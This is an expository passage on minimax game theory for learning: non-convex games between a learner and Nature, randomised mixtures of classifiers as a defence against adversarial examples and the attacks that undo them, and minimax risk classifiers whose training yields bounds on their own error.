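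A small game shows how much the failure of convexity matters. Nature picks x = 1 or x = −1, the correct answer is 1 in both cases, and the loss is squared error. The learner chooses from single-unit networks with parameters a and b between −1 and 1.

| What the learner may choose | Smallest worst-case risk | Largest Bayes risk with the same choices |
|---|---|---|
| One network | 1 | 1/2 |
| A random choice among networks | 1/2 | 1/2 |
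| An average of networks' predictions | 1/4 | 1/4 |

A single network predicts 0 for one of the two inputs, and Nature picks that input. If Nature has to commit first, its best prior gives the two inputs equal probability. The learner then fits one input perfectly and loses 1 on the other, for an average loss of 1/2. Choosing between relu(x) and relu(−x) with equal probability also gives a risk of 1/2 at each input. Averaging the two networks gives |x|/2, which predicts 1/2 at both inputs and lowers the squared error to 1/4. As with the failure-rate estimate, averaging is at least as good as choosing at random when the loss is convex. Under a loss of 0 or 1, the learner may need a random classifier, which is the subject of the next section.

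Petersen and colleagues found two further difficulties. First, for the activation functions used in practice, the set of functions that a network of fixed size can compute is usually not closed. For example, relu(nx) − relu(nx − 1) rises from 0 to 1 over an interval of length 1/n. As n grows, it approaches a sudden step, which no relu network can compute because relu networks are continuous. If the best function is such a limit, the weights can grow forever without reaching it, unless the user limits their size. Second, two networks can compute almost the same function even though no weights that produce the first function are close to any that produce the second.

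### When the order of play changes the value

Without convexity, the value of a game can depend heavily on who moves first. Suppose the learner picks a number x, Nature picks a number y, and the loss is sin(x + y). If the learner moves first, Nature can choose y = π/2 − x and make the loss 1. If Nature moves first, the learner can choose x = −π/2 − y and make the loss −1.

Jin, Netrapalli and Jordan (2020) used this function in *What is Local Optimality in Nonconvex-Nonconcave Minimax Optimization?* to show that a smooth game may have no saddle point, not even a local one. At a local saddle point, neither player can gain by a small move, so the slope must be zero. The slope is zero only where the loss is 1 or −1, but the learner can lower a loss of 1 by moving, and Nature can raise a loss of −1 in the same way.

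The learner and nature can close the gap by choosing at random. If the learner picks 0 or π with equal probability, the average loss is 0 for every y, because sin(y) and sin(y + π) cancel. Nature can guarantee an average loss of 0 in the same way. Jin and colleagues cite Irving Glicksberg's 1952 theorem that mixed strategies give the game a single value whenever the loss is continuous and both sets of choices are compact.

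For networks, this means keeping a collection of them and picking one at random for each use. Jin and colleagues proved that an even mixture of N networks comes within ε of the game's value if N is at least a constant times

d (LD/ε)² log(LD/ε),

where d is the number of dimensions in Nature's choice, L is the Lipschitz constant of the loss and D is a limit on the diameter of both sets. If Nature can alter 3,000 pixel values and LD/ε is 10, the formula gives about 700,000 networks, multiplied by the constant. Fewer may be enough, as in the sine game, but the theorem doesn't promise it.

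A gap between the minimax and maximin values can appear even when the loss is non-convex only in the learner's choice. *Optimality and Stability in Non-Convex Smooth Games* (Zhang, Poupart and Yu, 2022) gives the loss x⁴/4 − x²/2 + xy, which is linear in Nature's choice y but non-convex in the learner's choice x. If the learner moves first, Nature can make the loss arbitrarily large unless x = 0, so the learner picks 0 and the value is 0. If Nature moves first, it picks y = 0, the learner replies with 1 or −1, and the value is −1/4. An even mixture of 1 and −1 gives the learner an expected loss of −1/4 whatever Nature does, because the xy terms cancel.

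The learner deploys a predictor before the adversary responds, so the relevant quantity is the worst-case risk, which is well defined with or without a saddle point. Jin and colleagues point out that adversarial training has the same order, since the attacker sees the classifier before choosing the noise. Without a saddle point, however, the learner loses a way to prove that a predictor is the best available. Weak duality still holds, but in the sine game without randomised strategies, the best lower bound it gives is −1, while the true minimum is 1.

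### Local solutions that mislead

Training methods usually look for a local solution, because finding a global one is NP-hard in general. Jin and colleagues call (x*, y*) a *global minimax point* if x* has the smallest worst-case loss and y* is Nature's best reply to it. Such a point always exists if the loss is continuous and the sets are compact. At a *local minimax point*, two conditions hold:

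- No small change to y* raises the loss.
- No small change to x* lowers the largest loss that Nature can reach within a distance ε of y*, for any small enough ε.

This definition lets Nature respond to the learner's move. With the loss −x² + 5xy − y², the point (0, 0) is not a local saddle point, because the learner could lower the loss by changing x if Nature kept y at 0. But Nature can respond with y = 5x/2, which makes the loss 21x²/4. The learner therefore does better to stay at 0, so (0, 0) is a local minimax point.

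Jin and colleagues proved that the global solution may not be a local one. Their example is the loss 0.2xy − cos(y), with x between −1 and 1 and y between −2π and 2π. The learner's best choice is x = 0, with a worst-case loss of 1. Nature has two best replies, y = π and y = −π. Raising x above 0 increases the loss near y = π, and lowering x below 0 increases the loss near y = −π.

Suppose a search follows only the reply near π. The learner can then keep lowering the loss by reducing x until it reaches −1. Nature's best reply near π is now y ≈ 2.94, which gives a loss of 0.39, and this pair is a local minimax point. However, Nature could instead choose y ≈ −3.34, where the loss is 1.65. Training would appear to have reduced the worst-case loss from 1 to 0.39, but it would actually have raised it to 1.65.

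Other games have no local solution. Suppose the loss is y² − 2xy, where the learner chooses x and Nature chooses y, both between −1 and 1. Nature's locally best replies are at the ends, 1 and −1. Against y = 1, the learner gains by raising x until it reaches 1, where Nature gains by moving away from y = 1. Similarly, against y = −1, the learner gains by lowering x until it reaches −1, where Nature gains by moving away from y = −1. The game does have a global solution, x = 0, because its worst-case loss is 1 and every other x has a higher one.

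Local solutions are more reliable when Nature's problem is easy. Jin and colleagues proved that a global minimax point is also a local one if, for each x, every local maximum in y is a global maximum and the loss is strongly concave around it. This doesn't rule out other, worse local solutions. Zhang and colleagues rule them out by assuming that the loss is convex in x and concave in y, which makes every local minimax point in the interior a saddle point.

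The standard training method, *gradient descent ascent*, works like the alternating scheme in the previous section. If Nature's steps are far larger than the learner's, the points where the method can stably settle are local minimax points, except in degenerate cases where the loss has no curvature in some direction of y. Zhang and colleagues found that gradient methods often fail near local minimax points in these cases. The method may also never settle. With the loss xy, which is convex in x and concave in y, it does not converge to the saddle point at (0, 0) for any step size unless it starts there.

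Jin and colleagues also analysed a method that finds Nature's best reply to within ε before each of the learner's steps. This method follows the true worst-case loss, so the distant reply in the cosine example would not cause it to fail. After T steps, the expected squared slope of a smoothed version of the worst-case loss is at most a term of order 1/√T plus 4ℓε, where ℓ limits how fast the slopes of the loss can change. The second term does not shrink with more training. Even with ε = 0, a small slope means only that the learner is near a stationary point, which may not be the minimum.

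### Averages of small networks inside a larger one

Much of the convexity remains when the problem is stated in terms of functions rather than weights. Under squared error, the risk is convex in the learner's function and linear in Nature's prior. The remaining obstacle is that the functions a given architecture can represent may not form a convex set.

*A Limited-Capacity Minimax Theorem for Non-Convex Games* (Gidel, Balduzzi and colleagues, 2021) showed that this obstacle shrinks as networks grow. One of its examples is the Wasserstein GAN, a method for generating images. A *generator* network produces artificial images, and a *discriminator* network is trained to give real images higher scores than artificial ones. The payoff is the difference between the two average scores. It is linear in the discriminator's function and in the generator's distribution of images, but neither convex nor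 concave in the weights of either network.

Their proof has three steps:

1. Let each player combine any number of small networks, by averaging functions or by mixing distributions. The combinations form convex sets, so Sion's theorem gives the game a value.
2. Draw K small networks at random from the best combination. By Hoeffding's inequality, an even combination of these K networks does almost as well against any opponent. If each network has p weights, K = (4D²p/ε²) ln(4LR√p/ε) is enough, where D is the range of the payoff, L is its Lipschitz constant and R is the limit on each weight.
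3. Put the K networks side by side inside one wide network and multiply each one's output by 1/K. The wide network has Kp weights and computes the average exactly.

In the single-unit example, the third step builds ½·relu(x) + ½·relu(−x), a two-unit network that computes |x|/2.

The third step is harder for a generator, which turns random numbers into images. A mixture of two generators must produce an image from one or the other, but averaging their outputs would blur two images together. Gidel and colleagues therefore split the range of the random input into K intervals and use a different small generator on each. A ReLU network can only approximate the jumps between intervals, which adds an error that shrinks as R grows. Their construction works only if the random input is a single number, and they left higher dimensions as an open problem. This restriction does not apply when both players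 choose functions.

The theorem also assumes that the payoff is *bilinear*, meaning linear in each player's function or distribution. Squared error is convex but not linear in the prediction, so the theorem does not cover ordinary regression. Gidel and colleagues think they could drop the assumption, but the number of small networks would then depend on a quantity that is hard to bound.

The most serious limitation is the strength of the opponents. The theorem guarantees a pair of networks with p weights each that is nearly a saddle point, but only against opponents with about

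(ε/2D) √(p / ln(4LR√p/ε))

weights. Suppose the payoff has a range of 1, ε is 0.1, and L and R are both 1. By this formula, two networks with a million weights each are close to equilibrium against opponents with about 15 weights. With a billion weights each, the opponents may have about 420. The single-unit game shows what a stronger player could do. Among averages of single-unit networks, |x|/2 has the smallest worst-case risk, 1/4, but the two-unit network relu(x) + relu(−x) has no error at all.

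This proves that the weights exist, but not that training will find them, and it doesn't bound a deployed model's error against a full-strength opponent. Gidel and colleagues tested training on a version of Colonel Blotto, a game in which two commanders divide equal armies among several battlefields. They used three battlefields and a 16-dimensional random input, which the theorem does not cover. Over 40 runs, the estimated gain from a best reply to the trained strategy fell during training. They searched for that reply by gradient ascent, so a better one may exist.

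### Hidden convexity and the convergence of training

More recent work studies when gradient methods will find a saddle point. The key idea is *hidden convexity*, in which a loss is convex in a network's outputs but not in its weights. *Solving Zero-Sum Convex Markov Games* (2025) traces the idea of hidden convex–concave games to 2021 work that proved convergence to an equilibrium for such games in general. That work did not establish whether actual neural networks meet the conditions.

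The main condition concerns the *Jacobian*, the matrix of derivatives of the network's outputs with respect to its weights. Let h be the list of outputs on the training inputs, F(h) the loss and J the Jacobian. By the chain rule, the gradient with respect to the weights is Jᵀ∇F(h). Suppose that F is strongly convex with constant μ, and that J shrinks no direction of the outputs by more than a factor σ, its smallest singular value. Then

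‖Jᵀ∇F(h)‖² ≥ σ²‖∇F(h)‖² ≥ 2μσ² (F(h) − min F).

This is a form of the *Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition*. If σ is positive, the gradient is zero only when the loss is at its global minimum, so gradient descent cannot stop anywhere else. If σ is zero, gradient descent can stop at a higher loss. In the two-unit relu example, every derivative of the output is zero when all four weights are zero, so training that starts at this midpoint stays there, with a loss of E[x²].

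A game needs this condition for both players. Patel and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis (2025), in *Solving Neural Min-Max Games*, proved that it holds throughout training, with high probability, for two networks with one hidden layer each. They assume that:

- each player's own part of the loss is smooth and strongly convex in that player's outputs, and the part that links the players is linear in each one's outputs;
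- the activation function is smooth, which allows GeLU, a common smooth alternative to relu, but not relu itself;
- the initial weights are random draws from normal distributions with suitably small variances;
- the training inputs are varied enough to cover all directions;
- the width of each hidden layer is at least of order n³/d, up to logarithmic factors and constants, where n is the number of training examples and d is the number of input variables.

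The players take turns, each responding to the other's latest weights, because simultaneous steps can diverge even in games with hidden convexity. Patel and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis first show that random initial weights make σ safely positive. Since the network is smooth, σ stays positive in a region around the starting point. They then bound the total length of the path that training follows. In a wide enough network, the path is too short to leave this region, and the weights converge to a saddle point exponentially fast.

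With 1,000 examples and 100 input variables, the required width of n³/d is 10 million hidden units, and doubling the number of examples multiplies it by eight. Comparable results for ordinary training, without an opponent, require a width that grows only in proportion to n. The theorem also doesn't cover most practical networks, which are usually deep, with layers of moderate width.

Patel and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis also assume that a saddle point exists. To support this assumption, they argue that the weights stay in a bounded region and cite Gidel and colleagues, whose theorem for networks of fixed size gives only an approximate equilibrium against much smaller opponents. Patel and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis's own theorem concerns the convergence of training. The saddle point is for a loss computed on a fixed set of training examples, so it gives no information about the error on new inputs and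 does not bound a deployed model's worst-case risk.

A second theorem in the same paper fixes the weights and lets the two players choose the inputs, which resembles a search for damaging inputs to a classifier. When the players take turns, they again reach an approximate saddle point with high probability. But the theorem assumes random weights, as in a network before training, and a particular loss with a penalty on large outputs. It therefore does not solve the inner maximisation for a trained classifier.

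### Networks that are convex–concave by construction

Another approach is to design the network so that its output is convex in one input, x, and concave in the other, y, as Warin (2026) does in *Saddle Networks*. The inputs are the two players' choices, and the network learns the resulting payoff, such as the loss from decision x under conditions y. Training the weights is still a non-convex problem, but the learned game has a saddle point whenever x and y come from compact convex sets.

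The simplest version computes a sum of products e(x)·a(y), plus a convex function of x and a concave function of y. Each e is convex and non-negative, and each a is concave and non-negative. For a fixed y, the sum adds convex functions of x with non-negative multipliers, so it is convex in x. By the same reasoning, it is concave in y. The convex parts can come from *input-convex networks*, which use non-negative weights between hidden layers and convex, non-decreasing activation functions. Negating a convex part gives a concave one.

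The signs matter because a negative multiplier makes a convex function concave. In one version, Warin used a penalty to discourage wrong signs, and it had fallen to zero by the end of training. Another version needs no penalty because its components have known output ranges, which fix the signs.

Warin proved that these networks can approximate a convex–concave function as closely as desired when x and y are single numbers and the function's downward curvature in y is either convex or concave in x. The proof does not extend to higher dimensions, where the range of functions that the networks can represent is an open question.

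The experiments compared the networks with COMONet, an earlier architecture with built-in shape constraints. In one dimension, the saddle networks were more accurate on all nine test functions. On the hardest function, the version based on input-convex networks had a mean squared error of 0.007, compared with 3.64 for COMONet. With five dimensions for each player, COMONet was slightly better on some simple functions, with an error of 0.0006 against 0.0008 in one case, but the saddle network had about a tenth of COMONet's error on a function with a more complicated interaction between x and y.

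Warin's theorem proves that suitable networks exist, but not that training finds them, and it does not bound the error of a deployed model. A bound would follow from a proof that the learned payoff is within δ of the true payoff for every x and y. The true worst-case loss of any chosen x would then be at most δ above its worst-case loss in the learned game, which is comparatively easy to compute because the learned payoff is concave in y. The experiments do not establish such a δ because they measured only the average squared error, on a grid of 40,000 points in one dimension and on 500,000 random points in five dimensions.

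## Randomised classifiers and adversarial inputs

Under 0-1 loss, a random choice among classifiers can have a lower worst-case risk than any one of them. Researchers have studied such randomisation mainly as a defence against *adversarial examples*, inputs altered slightly to cause an error.

In the adversarial-examples game, each input x and its true label y come from a known distribution. The attacker may then move x by a distance of at most ε, which leaves the true label unchanged. The learner plays a *mixture* μ, a random choice among classifiers h. Its *adversarial risk* is

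R(μ) = E [ max over x′ within ε of x of P(h(x′) ≠ y) ],

where the average is over inputs and the probability is over the choice of h. The attacker knows the classifiers and their probabilities, but has to choose x′ before the draw.

### Two classifiers with different weak spots

Suppose classifiers A and B both label an unperturbed input correctly. The attacker can move the input to position a, where only A errs, or to position b, where only B errs.

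| Learner's choice | Error if the input moves to a | Error if the input moves to b | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| A or B with equal probability | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

If the attacker also picks a or b with equal probability, then A, B and every mixture of them err half the time. By weak duality, no mixture of A and B has a worst-case error below 1/2. The attacker's even split is therefore the least favourable distribution for this pair.

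Meunier, Scetbon and colleagues (2021), in *Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game*, give a fuller example. Half the inputs are at 0 with the label "minus", a quarter are at −1 and a quarter at 1, both with the label "plus", and the attacker can move any input by up to 1. One classifier answers "plus" only to the left of −1/2, and the other only to the right of 1/2. Each classifier alone has an adversarial risk of 1, but choosing between them at random with equal probability reduces the risk to 3/4. The attacker can still move every "plus" input to 0, where both classifiers are wrong, but can move each "minus" input to only one side, where only one classifier is wrong.

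*On the Role of Randomization in Adversarially Robust Classification* (Gnecco Heredia, Pydi and colleagues, 2023) gives an exact formula for the benefit of randomising. The formula uses the *matching penny gap*, named after a coin game. For each input, this gap is the total probability of the classifiers that the attacker could fool individually, minus the largest total probability of classifiers that the attacker can fool with a single move. The mixture's adversarial risk equals the average adversarial risk of its members minus the average gap. In the example above, the gap is 1/2 for inputs at 0 and zero elsewhere, so the risk is 1 − 1/4 = 3/4.

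A mixture therefore has lower risk than the best single classifier only if the average gap is larger than the difference between the members' average risk and the best member's risk. If the classifiers have parallel decision boundaries, one perturbation can fool two vulnerable classifiers at once, so the gap is zero and mixing does not help. At the other extreme, if a single input is surrounded by infinitely many straight boundaries, each exactly ε away in a different direction, the attacker can fool any one classifier but never two at once. A suitable mixture then has zero risk, although every member has a risk of 1.

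### Why fixed strategies may never settle

Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues (2020), in *Randomization matters How to defend against strong adversarial attacks*, proved that one version of this game has no *pure equilibrium*, meaning no saddle point in which both players use fixed strategies. They assume that:

- there are two labels, and both can occur anywhere in the input space;
- each classifier is the sign of a continuous function;
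- the attacker pays a penalty, with weight λ between 0 and 1, for either the share of inputs moved or the average distance moved.

When the attacker is penalised for the share of inputs moved, the best attack moves every correctly classified input within ε of the boundary across it and leaves the rest unmoved. The strips on either side of the boundary then contain only misclassified inputs. Reversing the classifier's answers there would lower its error, so the classifier is never a best reply to the best attack on it.

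The penalty matters because without it the attacker loses nothing by moving inputs pointlessly. If the inputs for each of the two labels follow a bell curve, the attacker can push every input towards the boundary, and the same boundary may still be the best one afterwards. Pinot and colleagues call this equilibrium trivial. Even when there is no equilibrium, there may still be a best fixed classifier.

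A second theorem shows how to improve on any fixed classifier h₁ by randomly mixing it with a second classifier h₂, which is trained as the best reply to the best attack on h₁. The mixture uses h₁ with a probability α greater than both λ and 1 − λ. If the attacker's penalty λ is 0.2 for each moved input and α is 0.9, fooling only h₂ gains 0.1, which is less than the penalty. Fooling only h₁ yields a net gain of 0.7, compared with 0.8 when h₁ is used alone. As the penalty shrinks to zero, α must approach 1 and the guaranteed improvement disappears. The theorem therefore doesn't cover an attacker who can move inputs without penalty, which is the kind that experiments usually simulate.

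### The duality gap closes for mixtures

Meunier and colleagues removed the penalty and let both players randomise. They proved that the value of the game then doesn't depend on who plays first. Their theorem places no convexity condition on the classifiers, which can be neural networks of any architecture. It requires the loss to be non-negative, bounded and upper semicontinuous in the input. For two labels, the 0-1 loss meets these conditions if the network's output is continuous and a tie counts as an error.

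The attacker chooses a distribution of altered data, in which each input moves at random within its own ball of radius ε and keeps its label. These distributions form a convex, compact set. The expected loss is linear in the attacker's distribution and in the learner's mixture, so Fan's minimax theorem applies. Fan's theorem requires only the attacker's set to be compact, whereas the version of Sion's theorem given earlier requires the learner's set to be compact.

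As a result, a least favourable distribution always exists, but an optimal mixture may not. The learner can always get arbitrarily close to the optimum, and can reach it if the parameter set is compact and the loss is lower semicontinuous in the parameters. The 0-1 loss can fail to be lower semicontinuous, because a network may be exactly at a tie for one set of weights and correct for all nearby ones. With a finite list of classifiers, an optimal mixture always exists.

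In the example with three positions, the least favourable distribution moves every "plus" input to 0 and each "minus" input to −1 or 1 with equal probability. Both classifiers then have an error of 3/4, the same as the mixture's adversarial risk.

By weak duality, the error of the best classifier on any such altered distribution is a lower bound on the adversarial risk of every classifier in the set. Using the error of an imperfectly trained network instead would overstate this bound, as with the trained estimators earlier.

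Meunier and colleagues also give an algorithm for choosing the probabilities when mixing a finite list of L classifiers. After T rounds, the best mixture found has an adversarial risk on the training data within 2δ + 2√(L/T) of the optimum under 0-1 loss, where δ is the error in computing the attack. With four classifiers and 10,000 rounds, the second term is 0.04. The first term is harder to control because finding the best attack is usually NP-hard.

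### Experiments with mixtures

Pinot and colleagues trained one network against attacks and a second on images altered to fool the first, then chose between them at random, with probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2. They tested the mixture on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, and let the attacker change each colour value by up to 8 on a scale of 0 to 255. The mixture labelled 55% of the attacked images correctly, compared with 42% for a single network trained against attacks.

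Dbouk and Shanbhag (2022) showed in *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* that this advantage came from a flaw in the attack. The attack changed each image in the direction that most increased the average loss of the mixture's two networks. They proved that, for linear classifiers, this amounts to attacking a classifier between the two, so the altered input may fool neither. Running an attack from ten random starting points normally makes it stronger, but here it slightly raised the mixture's measured accuracy.

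Their own attack works through the networks one at a time, starting with the most probable, and keeps a change to the input only if it does not raise the mixture's expected accuracy. It reduced the measured accuracy of one mixture on CIFAR-10 from 61.1% to 40.7%, below the 45.7% of a single network. The mixture also did worse than the single network in all 16 combinations of network, dataset and type of alteration they tried. For the CIFAR-10 mixture, the best probability for the second network was zero.

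Dbouk and Shanbhag also tested three networks trained to have different weaknesses. Each was about 87% accurate on images altered to fool one of the others, but failed completely on images altered to fool itself. If no alteration could fool two networks at once, an even mixture would be about 67% accurate. The older attack reduced its accuracy to 43.4% and the new one to 14.9%, which means that images altered by the new attack fooled about two and a half of the three networks on average. An attacker can target all the networks together, so the fact that attacks on one rarely work on another is poor evidence of a large matching penny gap.

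*Towards Optimal Randomized Strategies in Adversarial Example Game* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) compares the earlier methods with a new one that updates the networks and their probabilities together. The table shows the percentage of images classified correctly under two combined attacks. CIFAR-100 is a similar collection with 100 classes.

| Defence | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| One network trained against attacks | 47.6 | 23.2 |
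| Pinot and colleagues, two networks | 45.0 | 22.5 |
| Meunier and colleagues, four networks | 47.3 | 24.2 |
| Xie and colleagues, four networks | 49.4 | 25.5 |

This test did not reproduce the gain of just over one percentage point that Meunier and colleagues had reported on CIFAR-10. The new method gained 1.8 points, but each training step took over four times as long as for a single network. The tests used standard gradient attacks adapted to mixtures, so some of the gain may come from the weakness that Dbouk and Shanbhag found in such attacks.

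Xie and colleagues proved that an idealised version of their method converges to an equilibrium. The idealised version runs in continuous time, starts with infinitely many networks spread over a compact set of parameters, and needs a differentiable loss, which excludes the 0-1 loss. The method they tested updates at most four networks in discrete steps.

Dbouk and Shanbhag (2023), in *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations*, derived conditions under which mixtures of classifiers help and proposed a training method that performed well against strong attacks. Gnecco-Heredia (2023) argued in *Adversarial attacks for mixtures of classifiers* that no existing attack on mixtures had both of two desirable properties, and proposed a new attack with guarantees for linear classifiers with two labels.

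None of these accuracies is a certificate. One way to certify a mixture is to prove a bound on each network's adversarial risk (explained in a later section) and average the bounds. The average is a valid bound for the mixture because the matching penny gap is never negative. But since the average leaves out the gap, it can never show that the mixture is better than its best member.

### When the attacker knows the draw

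The benefit of mixing disappears if the attacker can see which classifier will run. The adversarial risk is then the average of the members' own risks. This average is 1 for A and B, and also in the three-position example. Dbouk and Shanbhag also assume that the draw is independent of the input. A system that computed its random seed from the image would break this assumption, and an attacker who knew the rule could work out the draw in advance.

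Repeated attempts are another problem. Gnecco Heredia and colleagues measure the average error over many uses, but an attacker may need only one success. If each attempt works with probability 1/2 and the system makes a fresh draw each time, the probability of at least one success in ten attempts is 99.9%. Reusing the same draw prevents this, but an attacker may then be able to discover the draw from the system's answers.

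### Why a vote does not inherit the mixture's bound

A company might prefer a system that always gives the same answer to the same input. Running all the networks and taking a majority vote would achieve this, but it produces a different classifier, which can have a higher adversarial risk. In the example with three positions, suppose the mixture uses the first classifier with probability 0.51 and the second with probability 0.49. The mixture's adversarial risk is 0.755. A vote weighted by these probabilities always follows the first classifier, so its risk is 1.

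The vote does satisfy a weaker bound: its adversarial risk is at most twice the mixture's, because it can be wrong only where classifiers with at least half the total probability are wrong. This bound is uninformative when the mixture's risk is 1/2 or more, as it was in the CIFAR experiments. It does not hold in general for averaging the networks' scores instead of their votes. If three networks give the correct one of two labels scores of 0.6, 0.6 and 0.1, two of them are right, but the average score is 0.43, which gives the wrong label.

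For classifiers that add random noise to their inputs, *Distributional Adversarial Loss* (2024) shows that fixing enough noise draws in advance gives a deterministic classifier whose adversarial loss is closely related to the original's.

Gnecco Heredia and colleagues consider two-label classifiers that answer "plus" when the mixture's probability of "plus" exceeds a threshold α. They proved that the average adversarial risk of these classifiers, over all α from 0 to 1, is at most the mixture's, so some threshold is always at least as good as the mixture. In the example with an even mixture, the risk is 1 for any α below 1/2. For any other α, the classifier always answers "minus" and has a risk of 1/2, so the average risk is 3/4.

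The theorem does not give the right α, and the usual choice of 1/2 may be bad. The theorem also shows why randomisation has no advantage when the learner may use any two-label classifier and the attacker faces no penalty. The mixture in the example was optimal only among mixtures of the original pair, which did not include "always answer minus".

With three labels, a random classifier can have lower adversarial risk than every fixed one. Suppose three equally likely inputs have different labels, and the attacker can move any two of them to a common position but cannot bring all three together. A fixed classifier gives one answer at each meeting point, so it can protect at most one of the three inputs, and its adversarial risk is at least 2/3. A classifier that chooses at random between the two possible labels at each meeting point has a risk of 1/2, which is the minimum.

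In *Unveiling the Role of Randomization in Multiclass Adversarial Classification*, Gnecco-Heredia, Sammut and colleagues (2025) used graph theory to study such conflicts for discrete data distributions. They identified three structural conditions that the possible inputs must meet for randomisation to help, and constructed several distributions with more than two labels where randomisation significantly reduces the smallest possible adversarial risk.

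## Classifiers whose training returns a bound on their own error

Mixing networks makes the learner's side of the game convex, but the attacker's best reply remains hard to compute. *Minimax risk classifiers* avoid both the non-convexity and the hard best reply. The learner may choose any classification rule, including random ones, and Nature may choose any distribution of inputs and labels for which a list of averages is close to those in the training data. Mazuelas, Zanoni and Pérez (2020), in *Minimax Classification with 0-1 Loss and Performance Guarantees*, showed how to solve this game with a linear programme. The value of the game is an upper bound on the classifier's error rate, so training produces both the classifier and the bound.

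### Setting up the game

Suppose an email provider wants to label messages as spam or legitimate, and the only input is whether an old keyword filter flags the message. The method has five steps:

1. Choose a *feature map* Φ, which turns each pair of an input and a label into a list of m numbers. Here the list has one number, which is 1 if the flag matches the label and 0 otherwise.
2. Average each feature over n labelled examples. Call the list of averages τ. Suppose the flag matches the label in about 90% of 738 messages, so τ is 0.90.
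3. Choose a margin for each average, and call the list of margins λ. For features between 0 and 1, a margin of √(ln(2m/δ)/(2n)) covers all m true means at once with probability at least 1 − δ. With one feature and 95% confidence, the margin is 0.05.
4. Let Nature choose any distribution whose feature means are all within λ of τ. Here the flag may match the label with any probability from 0.85 to 0.95, and Nature is free to choose how many messages are spam.
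5. Solve a convex problem for a list of m multipliers μ, which determine both the classification rule and the minimax risk R*.

In this example, the minimax rule is to follow the flag, and R* is 0.15. Under a least favourable distribution, the flag is wrong 15% of the time whether or not the filter has raised it, so no rule can have a lower error.

The game is convex on the learner's side because the learner chooses a probability for each label at each input, instead of the weights of a network.

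### Deriving the dual

Take any rule h, which gives label y to input x with probability h(y|x), and any list of multipliers μ. Write μ·τ for the sum of the products of their entries. The error of h under a distribution p is one minus the average of h(y|x). Adding and subtracting the average of μ·Φ gives

error = 1 − μ·E[Φ] + E[μ·Φ(x, y) − h(y|x)].

If p is in the uncertainty set, each feature mean differs from its estimate by at most its margin. An average also cannot exceed the largest value. Therefore,

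error ≤ 1 − μ·τ + λ·|μ| + max over x and y of [μ·Φ(x, y) − h(y|x)].

The learner wants the last term to be as small as possible. It is at most ν if h(y|x) is at least μ·Φ(x, y) − ν for every input and label. The probabilities at each input have to add up to one, so such a rule exists only if these lower limits never add up to more than one over any set of labels. The smallest ν that allows this is

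φ(μ) = max over x and C of [Σ μ·Φ(x, y) − 1] / |C|,

where C is any non-empty set of labels, |C| is its size and the sum is over the labels in C. The best bound is then

R* = min over μ of [1 − μ·τ + λ·|μ| + φ(μ)].

This problem, called the dual, is convex in μ because −μ·τ is linear, the margins are non-negative multiples of absolute values, and φ is a maximum of linear functions.

Every μ gives a valid upper bound, even if the search stops early, provided that φ is computed over all possible inputs. Mazuelas, Romero and Grünwald (2022) proved in *Minimax Risk Classifiers with 0-1 Loss* that the smallest of these bounds equals the minimax risk under mild conditions, for example when all the margins are positive and some distribution satisfies every constraint with strict inequality.

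In the spam example, the bound is 0.5 − 0.35μ for μ between 0 and 1, and 0.15μ above 1. At μ = 0, the bound is 1/2, the error of guessing at random between two labels. The bound reaches its minimum of 0.15 at μ = 1. φ is zero at that point, so the rule must assign probability one to the label that matches the flag.

### The link to maximum entropy

The idea comes from work by Peter Grünwald and Philip Dawid on the *maximum entropy principle*. The physicist Edwin Jaynes introduced this principle, which is to choose the distribution with the largest entropy among all those that fit the known facts. As Wu and Farnia (2026) recount in *The Maximum von Neumann Entropy Principle*, Grünwald and Dawid justified it with a game. They defined the generalised entropy of a distribution as its Bayes risk, which makes the distribution with the largest entropy Nature's equilibrium strategy.

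With logarithmic loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability forecast for the actual outcome, generalised entropy is Shannon entropy. With 0-1 loss, it is the error rate of the best classifier, so R* is the largest such entropy in the uncertainty set. *Minimax Generalized Cross-Entropy* (2026) applies the same approach to a wider family of losses. The resulting bound is on the chosen loss, which need not be the error rate.

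### What the bound guarantees

If the true distribution is in the uncertainty set, the error of the minimax rule is at most R*. If the margins were chosen so that the set contains the true distribution with probability at least 1 − δ, then R* bounds the error with confidence 1 − δ. This guarantee requires the training examples to be independent draws from the distribution on which the classifier will run.

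This guarantee doesn't require a limit on how complicated the rule is, because the bounds are valid for all rules at once whenever the true means are within the margins. A guarantee based on training error needs such a limit, since a rule chosen for its low training error may only have fitted the noise. Mazuelas and his co-authors also use the inequality above to bound the error of any other classifier over the same set, by keeping h fixed and minimising over μ. For a neural network, this requires the largest value of μ·Φ(x, y) − h(y|x) over all inputs, which can be very hard to compute.

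A second convex problem gives the smallest error that the rule could have over the set. In the spam example, this lower bound is 0.05, so with 95% confidence the true error is between 0.05 and 0.15. The lower bound applies only to this rule, and another rule might have a lower error under the true distribution. As the minimax risk, R* is a lower bound on other rules' worst-case error over the set, but not on their error under the true distribution.

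The minimax rule may have to randomise, but a user who wants consistent answers can always choose the label to which it assigns the highest probability. This deterministic rule has at most twice the error of the random one because, as with a majority vote, the random rule errs at least half the time wherever the deterministic rule is wrong. Its error is therefore guaranteed to be at most 2R*, or a smaller bound if the user solves the convex problem for the deterministic rule directly.

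In practice, the deterministic rule is often more accurate than the random rule. Mazuelas and colleagues compared them on ten datasets in 2022, and the deterministic rule never had the higher average test error. On a set of radar measurements, its error was 0.07, compared with 0.12 for the random rule.

### Bounds and measured errors

The experiments in the 2020 paper used small public datasets, mostly from medicine and finance. The features recorded whether each input variable was below certain thresholds. The table compares the bounds with the error measured by cross-validation, which repeatedly trains on part of the data and tests on the rest.

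| Dataset | Lower bound | Measured error | R* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mammographic | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.21 |
| Haberman | 0.24 | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| Indian liver | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.30 |
| Diabetes | 0.22 | 0.26 | 0.28 |
| Credit | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.17 |
| Glass | 0.22 | 0.36 | 0.47 |

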